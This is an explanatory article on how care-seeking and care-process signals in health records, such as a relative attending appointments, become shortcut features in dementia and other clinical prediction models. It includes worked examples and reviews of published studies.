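# Shortcut features in clinical prediction models: signs of care-seeking mistaken for signs of disease

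## How care-seeking gets into a health record and into a prediction

A clinical prediction model estimates the chance that a patient has an illness or will develop one. Many of these models are trained on electronic health records (EHRs), which are digital records of patients' diagnoses, tests, prescriptions, visits and notes. Clinicians and hospitals keep EHRs to treat patients and bill for the treatment, so the records reflect both how ill someone is and how that person came to see a doctor and what the doctor did next. A model can learn from either. For example, a doctor may note that a 78-year-old man's daughter came with him to a routine appointment, and a program that scores notes for dementia risk may then raise his score. The daughter may be there because her father's memory is failing. Or she may live nearby and be free that afternoon, in which case her presence mostly means that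 someone can tell the doctor about problems such as unpaid bills.

A feature is any input or internal quantity that a model uses, such as a code, a word or a count of visits. A care-seeking feature, such as the daughter's presence, reflects whether a patient, or someone acting for the patient, seeks care. A care-process feature, such as an order for a blood test, reflects what clinicians and institutions did. Both kinds often predict diagnoses well, but whether they predict illness depends on how illness comes to be recorded in the data.

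### From a symptom to a code

Before a disease shows up in a record, a symptom has to appear, someone has to notice it, the patient has to get to a clinic, a clinician has to test or examine them, and someone has to enter a code. Cases drop out at every step, more often for some kinds of patient than for others.

A relative is often the one who notices dementia. *Partner Bereavement and Detection of Dementia* (Forbes, Wong and colleagues, 2019) followed 247,586 people in British health records, half of whom had just lost a partner. In the first three months, the bereaved received dementia diagnoses at 1.43 times the rate of matched people whose partners were alive (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.71). Dementia takes years to develop, so bereavement can hardly have caused it that fast, and the researchers think the death exposed dementia that was already there. Over the whole follow-up,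 the bereaved were slightly less likely to be diagnosed (0.94 times the rate), even though earlier cohort studies had found more dementia among widowed people. The early effect shrank a lot when the researchers required two separate dementia diagnoses, so doctors may have mistaken grief for dementia in a few of the extra cases.

Living with someone can speed up or delay a dementia diagnosis. In the scoping review *Living alone with dementia is a neglected source of inequality*, four of the five studies that looked at timing reported later diagnosis for people living alone. But in *Prevalence and progress of underdiagnosis of probable dementia*, which covers 19 European countries, married people had a higher risk of going undiagnosed, possibly because they relied on a spouse. That fits the bereavement result, since a partner who handles the money and the medicines can hide an illness for years.

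Getting to a clinic takes money and time. In *Inequities in Dementia Diagnosis*, an analysis of a Brazilian survey of older adults, 83.1% of people with dementia had no diagnosis; the figure was 90.2% in the poorer regions and 76.0% in the richer ones. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) compared the conditions reported by 134,513 volunteers in the US All of Us research programme with those in their EHRs. More than half of the volunteers had put off care or struggled to afford it in the previous year. For 29 of 37 conditions, these volunteers' records were significantly more likely than other volunteers' records to lack a condition they had reported. Among people who reported hypertension, 47% of those with access problems had no record of it, against 41% of the others. That difference is modest next to the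 41% whose hypertension was unrecorded even without access problems. Some of these missing diagnoses will be due to patients misremembering or being treated at a hospital outside the programme.

Many abnormal test results never get a diagnosis code. In *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024) took seven conditions that a blood test defines, such as high potassium, and checked the codes against laboratory results from the same hospital stay. The codes had an average specificity of 0.984, so patients with normal results rarely got one. Average sensitivity was 0.203, which means about four in five patients with an abnormal result had no code for it. Coding also differed between two children's hospitals. By the same threshold, 5.7% of admissions in Toronto and 7.5% at Stanford had at least mildly raised potassium, but the corresponding code appeared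 on fewer than 0.1% of admissions in Toronto and 1.4% at Stanford. A model trained on both hospitals' codes would therefore predict a much higher risk of high potassium at Stanford than in Toronto.

Coders typically assign the codes in a health record after discharge, for reimbursement, and they sometimes code too little or too much, according to the tutorial *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*.

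### Features, labels and scores

To train a model, a developer describes each past patient by a set of features and attaches a label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict. In EHR work the label is often a diagnosis code. Training then adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible, whether or not the labels correctly record who had the disease.

The simplest such model is logistic regression. If an event has probability p, its odds are p/(1 − p). Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get the natural logarithm of the odds. A weight of 0.69 for "accompanied" doubles the odds when someone comes with the patient, a weight of 0 leaves them unchanged, and a weight of −0.69 halves them. Reading these weights is the simplest kind of dataset-wide inspection, which examines what a model uses across all patients instead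 of explaining one prediction. More complicated models need curves, averaged attributions (numbers for how much each feature moved the output) or, for text, sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as units people can often describe in words.

Three measures of performance come up constantly:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model scores a random case above a random non-case. Chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. It measures ranking only.
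- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. A model that catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else has a PPV of 47% if one patient in ten is ill, and about 7% if one in a hundred is.
- Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the outcome.

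A model can have a similar AUROC across groups and still miss more cases in some of them. Zink and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients would get a first record of type 2 diabetes within two years. Its AUROC was 0.754 overall and did not differ significantly by access to care. At the cut-off used to flag patients, however, the model caught 66.4% of new cases among people with standard access, 58.2% among those who had trouble paying and 57.0% among those who had delayed care. Adding an indicator of standard access to the model barely helped. Adding patients' self-reported conditions raised the share caught among those who had trouble paying from 58.2% to 69.4%, so thin records explain a good part of the gap. These figures count only recorded cases and treat undiagnosed diabetes as no diabetes. If undiagnosed cases are more common among people with poor access, the true gap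 is wider.

### Two probabilities multiplied together

Write D for having the disease, R for having a recorded diagnosis of it, and X for the patient's features. A diagnosis can land in the record of a patient who has the disease or of one who does not, so

P(R | X) = P(D | X) × P(R | D, X) + P(not D | X) × P(R | not D, X).

If doctors never record the disease in someone who is free of it, the last probability is zero and the second product vanishes:

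P(R | X) = P(D | X) × P(R | D, X).

*Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021) starts from this decomposition. The first factor is the chance of being ill, and the second is the chance that an existing illness passes through every step from symptom to code. A model that fits R well has learned their product.

Suppose 1,000 patients come to appointments with a relative, 1,000 come alone, and 10% of each group have the disease. Doctors diagnose 80% of the cases among accompanied patients and 40% among those who come alone.

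| | Accompanied | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Have a recorded diagnosis | 80 | 40 |
| Have the disease but no diagnosis | 20 | 60 |
| Risk that the model learns | 8% | 4% |

The model learns a twofold difference that does not exist in the disease. In a logistic regression, "accompanied" gets a weight of about 0.74, when the correct weight for predicting the disease is 0. The usual checks do not reveal this error. The model is perfectly calibrated against recorded diagnoses, and its AUROC of 0.59 against them is respectable for a single yes-or-no feature, but its AUROC against the disease is exactly 0.5. A clinic that used high scores to find people whose illness doctors had missed would search the wrong group, because 60 of the 80 missed cases are in the low-scoring group.

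Real records do contain false diagnoses. If doctors wrongly recorded the disease in 1% of the healthy people in each group, the recorded rates would be 8.9% and 4.9%, and the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.8.

How much harm the second factor does depends on whether it varies with the features. This problem is studied in positive-unlabelled learning, where some cases are labelled positive and everyone else is unlabelled. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys the field and uses medical records as a leading example, because a record lists the diseases doctors found but seldom those a patient doesn't have. If every case has the same chance c of being diagnosed, all the predicted risks are too low by the factor c, but patients are still ranked correctly, and dividing by c corrects the risks if c is known. If the chance depends on the features, the ranking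 can be wrong. With the diagnosis rates from the example, a woman who comes alone and has a 15% chance of disease scores 6%, while an accompanied man with a 10% chance scores 8%. Bekker and Davis expect the chance of diagnosis to vary this way in medicine, since whether a sick person visits a doctor depends on socioeconomic status and on how bad the symptoms are.

More data of the same kind does not help. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) describes the problem as ill-defined, because a low chance of being a case and a low chance of getting the label explain a missing label equally well. The recorded rates of 8% and 4% in the example above would also arise if 10% of accompanied patients and 5% of the others were ill and doctors diagnosed 80% of cases in both groups. So a weight of 0.74 on "accompanied" does not show whether the model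 has picked up care-seeking or accompanied people are sicker. Telling the two apart requires either examining a sample of patients in the same way, whether or not they sought care, or making an assumption from outside the data.

Shanmugam and Pierson take the second approach. They assume that within a group every case has the same chance of diagnosis, and that patients with the same symptoms are equally likely to be ill whichever group they belong to. These assumptions let them calculate the ratio of the disease's prevalence in two groups, but not the prevalence in each. The drawback is that the method attributes any remaining difference between patients with the same symptoms to diagnosis. That attribution is in question when a relative attends the appointment, since the daughter may have come because of a decline that is not yet in the notes.

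### Shortcut, proxy, leakage, confounder

People use these words loosely, and a single feature can earn more than one of them.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder, more realistic conditions. In a health record, a shortcut feature is one that predicts the label in the training data for reasons other than the disease, and that can fail when those reasons change. In the worked example, "accompanied" is a shortcut feature because it stops being predictive once the clinic starts testing everybody. Finding that a model encodes a suspicious quantity is not enough to show that it uses a shortcut. For *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained chest X-ray models on two versions of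 the same data, one in which age was correlated with the diagnosis and one in which it was not. Models from the two versions could encode about the same amount of information about age, but performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of patient age in the first version and 1.6% in the second.

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of an unmeasured one. Swiss insurers receive bills for outpatient care but no diagnoses, so *Identifying diseases in claims data using a machine learning approach* (Stucki, Kohler and Boes, 2025) used spending on drugs and services to predict 32 diseases. Spending on insulin, for example, is a good proxy for diabetes. But the researchers had diagnoses only for the 70,571 people who had been in hospital, about a tenth of the sample. When they applied the models to the rest, the resulting prevalence figures were close to earlier estimates for only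 a few diseases.

Leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that would not be available at the time of prediction. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay and reached an AUROC of 0.976. Cardiac arrest and brain death were among the strongest features. Hospitals finalise these codes after discharge, when the outcome is known. The team also reviewed 92 published studies that predicted outcomes within a hospital stay from the same family of public datasets, and found that 37 had used diagnosis codes from the same stay as features.

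A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them look more closely related than they are. The number of times a patient sees a doctor is the standard example in research on electronic health records, because each encounter is another chance to record any condition. *Design Considerations for Running Health System Based Trials* (Goldstein, 2019) reports that patients with a recorded weight-loss diagnosis had 3.98 times the odds of a depression diagnosis as patients without one. Adjusting for the number of encounters reduced the odds ratio to 2.37.

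### Informed presence

Goldstein, a biostatistician at Duke University, uses the term "informed presence" for the underlying problem that data exist in a record because someone had a reason to seek or give care. In his data, patients with a depression diagnosis had a median of 38 encounters, compared with 6 for patients without one. For weight loss, the medians were 45 and 7. Part of the difference is that ill people need more care. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists rated as severely ill (class 4 on the usual scale) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1), and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. A researcher who includes only patients with plenty of data therefore tends to select sicker patients.

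*Illustrating Informed Presence Bias in Electronic Health Records Data* (Phelan, Bhavsar and Goldstein, 2017) argues that where people seek care also matters. Goldstein gives the example of HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Higher values were associated with a higher rate of heart attacks when measured in outpatient settings (hazard ratio 1.07), but with a lower rate when measured in emergency departments (0.94), which makes no biological sense.

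Adjusting for the number of visits is the obvious remedy, but its effect varies by site. *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, a study of young adults, found a significantly stronger link between asthma and diabetes in the records than in health surveys, and methods that accounted for use of care weakened it. In *Leveraging health records to identify diagnoses associated with recurrent pregnancy loss*, patients with the condition had a median of 31 visits at Stanford, against 14 for the comparison group, while the medians at the University of California, San Francisco, were 42.5 and 41. Controlling for visits weakened the associations noticeably at Stanford but only slightly in San Francisco. The paper's main results omit the adjustment because frequent visits can be a consequence of a disease as well as a cause of its diagnosis, and adjusting for a consequence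 can remove part of a true association.

Vader, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Informed presence in electronic health record data*, treat visits as a collider, a variable that two others both influence. If steroid treatment and infection each bring a patient in for testing, data from visits alone will overstate the association between them. They studied 271 children with organ transplants. When they reweighted the observations to offset the uneven testing, the rate ratio between steroids and cytomegalovirus in the blood dropped from 1.83 to 1.37. The two confidence intervals overlap heavily (1.02 to 3.28 and 0.73 to 2.57), so the study is more useful as an example of the correction than as an estimate of the bias.

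Unlike researchers who want to estimate an association correctly, many people who build prediction models welcome informed presence. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, reviewed 36 articles on methods for handling it in prediction. Twenty-four of the articles added a feature to the model that marks whether a measurement exists or summarises how often staff took it. Sisk and colleagues recommend that developers consider such methods, because a doctor's decision to order a test can carry useful information about the patient.

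Using monitoring patterns as predictors has risks, because monitoring habits differ between wards and change with guidelines. After a hospital adopts a model, staff start measuring the model's inputs more often, so a missing value no longer means what it meant in the training data. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) demonstrates this with synthetic data. A feedback loop can also form, in which a high score prompts closer monitoring, which then raises the next score.

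Sisk and colleagues considered gaps in the features but not in the outcome, which limits the case for using informed presence. A count of blood tests helps predict deaths recorded in a national register because sicker people get more tests. If the label is a diagnosis code, the count also measures how many chances doctors had to enter that code, and they had far fewer with a patient who had 6 encounters than with one who had 38.

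## Dementia models: a relative at the appointment as a predictor

Two large dementia models, one British and one American, include predictors that seem to record a relative's involvement in a patient's care. Neither team called these predictors shortcuts, and the evidence so far supports more than one interpretation.

### A British model built on GPs' codes

Ford, Rooney and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying undetected dementia in UK primary care patients*, aimed to find people whose general practitioner (GP) had not yet noticed their dementia. They used the records of 93,120 patients from a national GP database, half of whom had received a first dementia code between 2000 and 2012, at about 65 or older. They matched each of these patients with a control of the same age and sex, at the same practice, who never received a dementia code. The median age was 82.6.

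The team chose the features by hand, drawing on a review of earlier studies and asking 21 local GPs what often appears in a record in the three years before a dementia diagnosis. Six GPs mentioned missed appointments, and six mentioned falls. The researchers then removed every feature that showed a GP already suspected dementia, such as memory complaints, cognitive tests and referrals to memory clinics. Seventy features remained, including "third party consultation", which marks a consultation with someone other than the patient. Each feature was recorded as yes or no, because counts would have depended more on how often people visited. Each entered the model twice, once for the last year before diagnosis and once for the four years before that.

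Four of the five model types tested, including logistic regression and a neural network, reached an AUROC of about 0.74. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of people without dementia, logistic regression detected 22% of cases. Its PPV would be 25% in a population where 7.1% have dementia, the British figure for people over 65. At the same false-positive rate, the neural network detected 30% of cases, and its PPV would be 31%.

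A follow-up study gives an idea of how much the discarded features would have added. In *Automated detection of patients with dementia whose symptoms have been identified*, Ford, Sheppard and colleagues (2021) looked for patients whose GP knew about the dementia but had never entered the code for it. They therefore deliberately included signs that the GP suspected dementia: memory complaints, cognitive tests, referrals, Alzheimer's prescriptions and annual dementia reviews. In the same database, the AUROC rose to 0.87–0.90, and to 0.90–0.94 with keywords from notes and letters. These high figures are not surprising, because some of the features, such as the annual review, normally follow a diagnosis.

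The 2019 model's features excluded what GPs had written about memory, but they could still reflect a family's suspicion. If a daughter makes an appointment to talk about her father's forgetfulness, the features omit the memory complaint but include the third-party consultation.

### Reading the weights

To get a list of features short enough to read, the researchers used the LASSO, a form of logistic regression that penalises large weights. Training minimises

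(misfit to the labels) + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₖ|),

where each β is the weight of one feature and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and those features drop out. Since every feature is a yes or no, the remaining weights are directly comparable.

Half the people in the sample were cases, a far higher share than in any real practice. This kind of sampling distorts the constant term of the regression but has little effect on the weights, so it is reasonable to apply them to a realistic starting risk. The table below applies the weights for the last year before diagnosis to a starting risk of 7.1%.

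| Recorded in the last year | Weight | Odds multiplied by | Risk, starting from 7.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party consultation | 0.85 | 2.3 | 15% |
| Did not attend | 0.56 | 1.8 | 12% |
| GP home visit | 0.55 | 1.7 | 12% |
| All three | 1.96 | 7.1 | 35% |
| Behaviour change | 1.99 | 7.3 | 36% |
| Cancer | −1.06 | 0.35 | 2.6% |

The three administrative codes together raise the risk about as far as a recorded change in behaviour does, although none of them describes a symptom. The percentages are only illustrations, because an 83-year-old starts well above 7.1% and someone with none of the 70 features starts below the average for their age. A weight also doesn't measure how common a code is. The largest weight in the model, 2.31 for disorientation and wandering, matters little to the overall ranking if few patients have the code.

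Ford and colleagues describe the strongest features, including the administrative codes, as either early symptoms of dementia or signs of growing frailty. They allowed any feature associated with dementia "for any reason" because they wanted to detect the disease, not explain it. That is a fair choice for a detection tool, but some of the weights are hard to account for by symptoms or frailty alone.

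A home visit in the last year, for example, has a weight of 0.55, but one in the four years before that has a weight of −0.11. If home visits only marked frailty, the earlier ones should also raise the score a little. Instead, the highest score goes to people whose home visits are new. A recent decline would produce this pattern, but so would a GP's recent suspicion of dementia, because a worried GP may decide to visit.

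Family history of dementia is a clearer case. It has a weight of 1.14 when recorded in the last year and none when recorded in the earlier period. Few people in their eighties can have learnt within the past twelve months that a parent had dementia. More likely, a GP who already suspected the disease asked about the family and recorded the answer. If so, the team tried to remove care-process features but missed this one.

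The negative weight for cancer probably has a similar origin. *Predicting dementia from primary care records* (Ford, Greenslade and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 20 European studies and found that several physical illnesses, including cancer, were less common in people with Alzheimer's disease. Ford and colleagues suggested three explanations. Doctors may prefer to diagnose vascular dementia in people with such illnesses, GPs may under-record physical illness in people with poor cognition, or the protection may be real, for instance because a resistance to cell death promotes cancer and preserves neurons. The first can hardly account for the weight of −1.06, because the 2019 model pooled all types of dementia. Real protection also fits badly, because an inherited trait should not matter only in the last twelve months, yet the LASSO dropped cancer codes from the four years before that. Of the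 three explanations, this leaves under-recording. Another possibility, which the review does not mention, is that someone with advanced cancer may die before anyone investigates their memory and would then count as a control.

### Two patients with the same disease

Suppose two women of the same age have equally severe dementia, and neither has any symptom on record. One has a daughter who phones the practice after her mother misses an appointment and then asks the GP to visit. The three resulting codes raise the mother's predicted risk from 7.1% to 35%. The other woman lives alone and has no family nearby, so nobody phones or asks for a visit. Her predicted risk rises to 12% if she forgets an appointment and stays at 7.1% if she never makes one. A practice that called in its highest-scoring patients would see the first woman, whose daughter is already seeking help for her.

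The training labels make this worse, because people with undiagnosed dementia count as controls. In England in 2017, roughly a third of people with dementia lacked a diagnosis. At that rate, about 2.5% of over-65s without a dementia code have the disease. That is too few to change the AUROC much, but they are the people the tool is meant to find. In their follow-up paper, Ford and colleagues acknowledge that patients who eventually receive a code may differ systematically from those who never do.

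There is some direct evidence that people with diagnosed and undiagnosed dementia differ. In *Undiagnosed dementia and mortality among older adults*, a study of older adults in the United States and Brazil, people with undiagnosed dementia did about as badly on cognitive tests as people with a diagnosis, and worse on language, but in both countries they were less likely to have memory complaints. In the United States they were also more likely to be frail. So frailty may raise a patient's score in a British model while making a diagnosis less likely in American practice, where a doctor dealing with several physical problems may not get round to checking memory.

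### "Informant" in American notes

*Predicting Onset of Dementia Using Clinical Notes and Machine Learning* (Hane, Nori and colleagues, 2020) used insurance claims and health records from more than 50 American health systems. The label was a first diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, a related dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Each patient's data covered two years, ending either at the diagnosis or between three and eight years before it.

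They took one precaution against care-seeking that the British team did not. In the training data, they matched each case with four controls on age, sex, calendar year and number of encounters with the health system. A model trained this way can't learn simply that people with more visits get more diagnoses. They left the test data unmatched, as real patients would be.

With clinical notes included, the AUROC was 0.94 using data up to the diagnosis, 0.70 using data that ended three years earlier, and 0.58 using data that ended eight years earlier. Including the notes raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 at diagnosis, but only from 0.67 to 0.70 three years earlier.

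The features the model relied on explain the drop. The model was a gradient boosting machine, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Each split in a tree divides patients by one feature, and the split's "gain" is how much it improves the model's fit. A feature's share is the gain from all the splits that use it, divided by the total gain. At the time of diagnosis, five features representing "dementia", "memory loss" and closely related terms accounted for 51% of the gain. Brain scans and neuropsychological tests were also on the list. The model was therefore recognising patients whose doctors had already written about dementia or were investigating it. That may be useful for recruiting people to clinical trials, which was one of the team's aims, but it is much easier than predicting the disease.

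The word "informant" and the number of encounters, which both relate to care-seeking, rank lower and each have 0.4% of the gain. Both shares are small, but age has only 0.5%, partly because the team had matched on it. After matching, the number of encounters carries little information by itself, but a tree can still use it by splitting on mentions of memory loss as well, because one mention in five visits may mean something different from one in fifty.

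Gain measures how much a feature improves the trees' fit, but unlike a regression weight, it has no sign. The 0.4% gain for "informant" therefore doesn't show whether the word raises or lowers the score. It may also understate the word's importance, because some of the gain may have gone to correlated words.

In memory clinics, an informant is usually the relative or friend who describes how the patient manages at home, so the word may be a sign that an assessment was already under way. But Hane and colleagues could not check how doctors had used it, because they had no access to the raw notes. They received only a list of extracted terms, each with a label such as "present" or "denies" and sometimes a family member. The software had attributed "informant" to a relative, and the team then used simple word matching to put that relative in a class called "other family". They warn that this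 matching may contain errors. The word could have come from a heading on a form, a sentence about a niece who came along, or something else.

The paper's text about family terms also doesn't quite match its table of important features. According to the text, the only family term that remained among the important predictors is a history of Alzheimer's disease in the immediate family, and only in the models for three, four and five years before diagnosis. But the table for the time of diagnosis lists "informant" as an "other family" term. Perhaps the team meant only family medical history, which would exclude "informant". If the text is otherwise right, "informant" was unimportant in the models for the years before diagnosis, which would support the idea that the word appears when doctors begin to test for dementia.

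### Evidence that a companion signals decline

In the 2018 review, Ford and colleagues found no study that had used missed appointments, missed prescriptions or consultations by family members to predict dementia. They proposed all three as possible signs of changed behaviour. This is sensible because someone who has always come to appointments alone and now needs a son to get there on the right day has probably lost some ability.

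Some of the best evidence for this comes from a memory clinic in Tokyo. Daté, Sugiyama and colleagues (2020) recorded whether patients came to their first visit alone, in *The utility of simple questions to evaluate cognitive impairment*. Specialists then examined all of the patients with brain scans and a long series of cognitive tests, so the diagnosis did not depend on a relative pushing for an assessment, at least once the patient had reached the clinic.

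| Final diagnosis | Came alone | Came with someone |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 29 | 15 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 11 | 44 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 2 | 46 |

Of the 42 people who came alone, only two had Alzheimer's disease. In this clinic, coming alone divided the odds of Alzheimer's disease by about ten. Coming with someone multiplied them by only 1.6, because most patients with mild impairment and a third of those with normal cognition also came with someone.

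Age accounts for some of the difference. The patients with normal cognition were 71 on average and those with Alzheimer's disease were 81, and older people may bring a companion regardless of their memory. But the patients with mild impairment were 80 on average, nearly the same age as the Alzheimer's group, and 20% of them came alone, compared with 4% of the Alzheimer's group. So a relative's presence does seem to carry information about the disease.

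This result is harder to apply to a GP's record. The reassuring sign in Tokyo was that a patient came alone, and the British model has no feature for that. A third-party code may be missing because the patient came alone, because nobody recorded the companion, or because the patient never came. The Tokyo clinic also saw only people who managed to get there. Daté and colleagues point out that the sign is no use for people without family, and that their patients lived in a city where generous welfare allows older people to live alone even with dementia.

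They also recorded whether patients turned to their companion for help when the doctor asked a question. Among those with a recorded observation, 15 of 26 people with Alzheimer's disease did this, as did 11 of 30 with mild impairment and none of the nine with normal cognition. This sign also depends on having a companion, but it describes the patient's behavior. A note that "the daughter answered for him" is probably better evidence of dementia than a note that she was in the room.

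### Evidence for family support and local habits

A relative can also speed up a diagnosis even when the patient is no more ill. Paek, Fortinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Insights Into Dementia Diagnosis Trajectory and Clinical Practice Patterns*, followed 581 outpatients in Connecticut from their first recorded memory complaint to a diagnosis of dementia. The median delay was 342 days. Compared with patients whose main caregiver was their husband, those cared for mainly by their wife received the diagnosis 250 days sooner (95% confidence interval 62 to 437 days), and those cared for mainly by a daughter received it 177 days sooner (8 to 346).

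This suggests that the caregiver's relationship to the patient affects how quickly the patient is diagnosed, but the study is weak evidence for a shortcut. Half of the patients had no caregiver relationship on record, and only 26 had a husband as caregiver. Patients cared for by a wife are mostly men, and the published regression does not include the patient's sex, so doctors may have diagnosed men faster. Everyone in the study was eventually diagnosed, but a comparison between people with and without a relative would need patients who were never diagnosed.

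Having a relative doesn't always make a diagnosis more likely. In the European survey *Prevalence and progress of underdiagnosis of probable dementia*, married people were more likely to go undiagnosed. So were people who used outpatient services, so contact with doctors is evidently not enough to ensure a diagnosis. Nursing home residents were less likely to go undiagnosed, possibly because staff observe them more closely. "Living in a nursing home" has a weight of 0.31 in the 2019 British model, and it too may reflect both a higher rate of dementia and a better chance that someone notices it.

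The predictor also depends on GPs' recording habits. For the 2021 sequel, Ford and colleagues asked 17 GPs which words they might write when they thought a patient was developing dementia. All 17 suggested "memory" and six suggested some expression of family concern, but only one suggested "third party consultation". GPs who don't think of that phrase may well use the code inconsistently too.

The 2019 study took every control from the same practice as the case, so the weight of 0.85 cannot be due to some practices both recording more relatives and diagnosing more dementia. Within a practice, people who were later diagnosed had more of these entries, other features being equal. Recording habits matter more when other practices use the model. In a practice that never enters the code, no patient can get the extra 0.85, so a patient whose family comes to every appointment gets the same score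 as an otherwise identical patient with no family.

### How relatives get into the notes

Relatives appear far more often in free text than under a single administrative code, but those mentions are hard to interpret. In *Systematic Identification of Caregivers of Patients Living With Dementia*, Martin, Lyons and colleagues (2025) searched the records of 789 people in Colorado with dementia and behavioural disturbances for words such as "daughter", "spouse" and "carer". These words appeared in 26% of 662,536 encounter-note texts, 34% of patient-portal messages and 14% of problem-list entries. Almost every patient had at least one such word in their records.

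For people who already have advanced dementia, the presence of a caregiver word doesn't distinguish one patient from another. The number of times it appears might, but Martin and colleagues warn that templates and copied notes inflate the counts. Staff can paste one conversation with a daughter into ten later notes. The caregiver's relationship to the patient is also uncertain, because 49% of the patients' known children appeared next to a word for another kind of caregiver as well.

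Mahmoudi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Caregiver Availability Using Medical Notes With Rule-Based Natural Language Processing*, ran into the same difficulty at a hospital in Michigan. They had to delete "family medicine", which is a department, and everything under the heading "family history", which lists relatives who may no longer be alive, before their program could look for caregivers. The program then had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 93% for recognising notes that mentioned an unpaid caregiver. A dementia model that simply counts the word "family" would count these irrelevant uses too.

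How often notes mention relatives also depends on the type of note. Mahmoudi and colleagues found terms for unpaid caregivers in 83% of notes from patient care conferences and in 76% of social workers' notes. Staff write such notes when a patient needs help arranging care, so the number of mentions partly reflects how much help the hospital is already organising.

### Newer models built on notes

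In *Early prediction of Alzheimer's disease using longitudinal electronic health records*, Li, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tried to separate symptoms from use of care. They compared 61,537 US veterans who had an Alzheimer's diagnosis with 234,105 controls, matched on age, sex, ethnicity, other illnesses, neighbourhood deprivation and use of health services. Experts drew up 122 keywords for symptoms and problems, such as "memory", "mood" and "getting lost". In the fifteen years before diagnosis, the number of keywords per patient rose from 9.4 to 57.7 a year among cases, and from 8.2 to 20.3 among controls.

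People with more notes will have more keywords, so the team also divided the counts by the number of notes, and the pattern remained. As a check, they counted words for skin problems, such as "rash" and "eczema". Relative to the number of notes, these were about equally common in cases and controls, so doctors were evidently not just writing more about everything.

The skin words don't rule out that doctors were writing more about dementia in particular because they suspected it. The method ignores context, so "good mood" and "mood dysphoric" both count as a mention of mood, and a clinician who goes through a checklist and finds nothing wrong still adds keywords. Keyword mentions rose most steeply in the last two years before diagnosis, when notes from geriatric and cognitive clinics also increased most. The AUROC rose in a similar way, from 0.58 ten years before diagnosis to 0.71 at three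 years, 0.77 at one year and 0.86 on the day before. The three-year figure is almost identical to the 0.70 that Hane and colleagues reached in a different population with a different method. A good part of the accuracy in both models seems to come from the period when the diagnostic process is already under way.

The model still performed well at veterans' medical centres it had not been trained on, with an AUROC of 0.86 on the day before diagnosis. This suggests that it works across different hospitals, but all of these centres belong to one health system, and 98% of the patients were men. Men of that generation are more likely than women to have a living spouse who can describe their symptoms.

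The model's top features include activities of daily living, memory, attention and anxiety, but no words for relatives. Their absence is weak evidence about the role of relatives, since the experts had chosen the keywords to describe symptoms. Some of the features may still come from what relatives told the doctor. A person with dementia often doesn't notice their own trouble with money or medicines, and the doctor usually hears about it from someone in the household.

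Models that use all the words in a note, instead of a list chosen by experts, pick up stranger predictors. *Predicting explainable dementia types with LLM-aided feature engineering* ranked words and phrases by their logistic regression weights for each type of dementia. For Alzheimer's disease, the top features included "he", "died", "the patient" and an abbreviation for a chest X-ray. None of these refers to a relative, and the paper advises caution with such models because their reasoning does not match a clinician's. The evidence that a relative's presence itself drives dementia scores therefore comes mostly from the British third-party code, with weaker support from "informant".

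### Data that would separate the readings

The timing of the British code counts against the simplest version of the family-support reading, though it does not settle the matter. "Third party consultation" has a weight of 0.85 in the last year before diagnosis, but the LASSO dropped it for the four years before that. Whether a person has a helpful family is fairly stable, so if the code only marked such families, it should have some weight in the earlier years too.

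If a daughter's presence at an appointment leads the GP to investigate, the diagnosis follows within months, so the appointment necessarily falls in the last year before diagnosis. Her father may have been just as ill two years earlier, and so may a neighbour who has no daughter. Records that date dementia by its diagnosis therefore can't be used to distinguish a relative who came because the patient was declining from one who only prompted the diagnosis.

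A better test would assess the cognition of a random sample of older patients, including those who rarely see a doctor, and ask each of them whether a partner or child lives nearby. Researchers could then compare patients with and without a third-party code among those who have a relative nearby and similar recorded symptoms. If the code reflects decline, the odds of dementia on assessment should be about 2.3 times as high in the group with the code. If it reflects only detection, the two groups should have about the same rate of dementia and differ only in how many already have a diagnosis. If one in ten people without the code had dementia, roughly 180 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 2.3-fold difference in odds.

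Reading a sample of the consultations in which the code was recorded would also help, and would cost less. The same code can be entered when a son reports that his mother gets lost, a neighbour collects a prescription or a granddaughter interprets, but only the son's report is evidence about dementia.

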